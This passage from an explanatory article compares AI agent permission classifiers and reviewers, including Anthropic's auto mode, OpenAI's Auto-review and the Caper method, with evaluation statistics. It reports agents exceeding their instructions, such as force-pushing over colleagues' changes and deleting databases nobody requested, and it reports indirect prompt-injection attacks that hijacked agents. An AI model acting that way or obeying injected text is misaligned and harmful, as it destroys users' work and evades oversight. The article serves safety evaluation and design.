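An agent can delegate part of its work to a subagent, which runs in its own conversation with the main agent's instruction as the user message. Suppose a user asks why a test is failing, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete some old databases. A classifier that reads only the subagent's conversation will find a clear instruction to delete them, apparently from a user, followed by a matching tool call.

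Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task. The real user's messages are still available at that point, so the classifier can detect that the agent, not the user, proposed the deletion and block the subagent from starting. The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read might have hijacked it. If this second check finds a problem, the runtime passes the results back with a warning.

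### The first evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flags.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
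|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage cut wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also missed more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes.

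With only 52 actions, 17% means about nine misses. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying miss rates that fit such a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. This accounts only for random sampling error. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same set to tune the first stage and compare the alternative inputs, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases.

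### Consent stretched beyond its scope

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated a real instruction as permission for something the instruction did not name. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR", referring to a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of those changes and can erase other people's work. The user had not asked it to replace the history.

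This is the same problem as in the finance head's email about €180 on another order. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may click "allow" repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. Earlier approvals are therefore poor evidence that they would want the same decision next time.

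*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness independently, using 128 requests written so that the purpose was clear but the target, reach or level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits inside the project folder. Agents often got the same effect by editing a file when the expected command-line tool was unavailable. But even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous requests. Their result is a poor estimate of how often auto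 mode fails in ordinary work, but it shows that the problems caused by vague consent extend well beyond the nine or so misses Anthropic found.

### People against the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor told 1,053 paid testers that they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

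Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers had also approved 110 of them. If these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. This is a reason not to add a routine approval click after the classifier, at least for reviewers who pay this little attention.

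Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, not from the same people as they tired. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The command was also an easy case for the classifier. It was clearly dangerous and had replaced an unrelated request, so the conversation was unlikely to contain a real instruction that the classifier could read too broadly as authorizing it.

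In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people performed much better with other kinds of action. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, with any recipient, data or amount involved.

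People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make them catch more. A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

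Plain language and a short session may both have led these people to refuse more often than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differ too much to separate the causes. Approval also means different things in the two studies. Someone who reads about the lounge pass and decides to buy it has authorized the purchase, even though it was not part of the original task, whereas a tester who approves an obviously destructive command in a coding exercise has more likely failed to read it.

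### Injection tests and real sessions

Anthropic also commissioned an injection test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. The testers ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times against each model. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as fraud or data theft. The table compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar reviewer named Auto-review.

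| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. These models resisted the attacks so well that auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode added. Codex's reviewer stopped far more attacks because far more got past the model.

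A result of zero failures also does not rule out a moderate failure rate. If all 720 attempts on one model were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are probably not independent, and counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises that upper limit to about 4%.

The comparison with Codex has other weaknesses. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made them more or less effective against OpenAI's model. It tested both products through its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

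Weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Rehberger succeeded in up to 80% of attempts and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the samples were very small, with the main attack succeeding in three of five runs. It adds that the response to Rehberger named isolating the system and controlling its network access as the real protection. Even a few successes show that the result of zero in 720 does not extend to every kind of attack.

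Apollo Research, another company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is better evidence of improvement than results on known attacks alone, although neither figure estimates the miss rate in normal use.

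Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flag a different share of sessions in each mode, the gap might not hold across all sessions.

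Anthropic, which sells the product, published or commissioned the tester study, the injection test, Apollo's work and the analysis of flagged sessions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly clicking to approve actions. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and asks for independent confirmation of the injection results. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

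### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex asks for approval only when an action needs to go outside its sandbox. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

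According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer receives tool results and the messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information. Such a reviewer could check whether job abc123 came from a search, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do, but it may also read an attacker's text or the agent's excuses. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, but do not say whether either kind of text was the cause. The Trajectory Labs test cannot show which design is better, because the two products also used different models.

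In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering. They judged many of the additional misses not serious enough to block. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests. That figure measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

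When a Codex user overrules a refusal, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the retry too. A similar action later needs its own approval.

### Approving effects instead of commands

A reviewer can know exactly what the user wanted and still not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is supposed to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes only build output in one project but also destroys the source code in another. A reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

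Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for deleted or overwrote a file without the user's knowledge, and paired each with a harmless version. With auto mode on, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and in 14.8% of the 682 tasks in SABER, a broader benchmark. Wu and colleagues used a small OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so these figures do not describe the product as Anthropic ships it.

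Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records the changes, gives a second model a short report, and then either keeps the changes or restores the original workspace. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and 10.0% on SABER.

The reviewer also blocked fewer harmless commands when it had the report. In a separate version outside Claude Code, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. Asking the model to predict the effects did not reduce the false alarms.

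Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, and they did not test attackers who knew how Caper works. The method also works only for actions that software can rehearse and undo, such as changing files, and not for actions such as sending a payment.

### When a person should still approve

Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its figures suggest that such reviews should be rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating a reviewer who tires, without human subjects. In the simulation, sending the reviewer more actions can lead to a worse outcome than sending fewer.

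Human approval is most useful when an action is hard to undo and the user's words leave its scope unclear, as with the force-push or a large refund based on an approval the agent found in a document. For reversible work, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, with a way to roll them back. It also suggests having agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently engage more with plans, though many may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is unsafe.

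Current approval prompts give a careful person little information for judging a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests requests that leave the action, the target or the extent of the effects unspecified. An approval prompt should specify all three. It should also show whether the user can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, and where the agent got any detail the user did not supply. The table gives this information for two invented approval prompts.

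| What the prompt shows | The pull request | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Force-push, replacing the shared history | Pay a refund |
| Target | The branch "checkout-fix" | Order 4471 and the customer's account |
| Reach | Removes 14 changes by two colleagues | €1,800, paid once |
| Can the user undo it? | Only from someone else's copy | Not without the customer's cooperation |
| Source of the details | The agent chose to force-push; the user said "Clean up the PR" | The order number comes from a short story in the shared folder |

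Ordinary code should fill in these fields from the tool call and the runtime's records. If the agent wrote them, it could repeat the mistake that the approval is supposed to catch, such as describing the story as a finance record. The approval should cover only the action shown, as an override does in Codex. These details would give the head of finance a good chance of noticing the leaving-party story if she reads them. The studies don't show how many people would still read them after 50 other requests.
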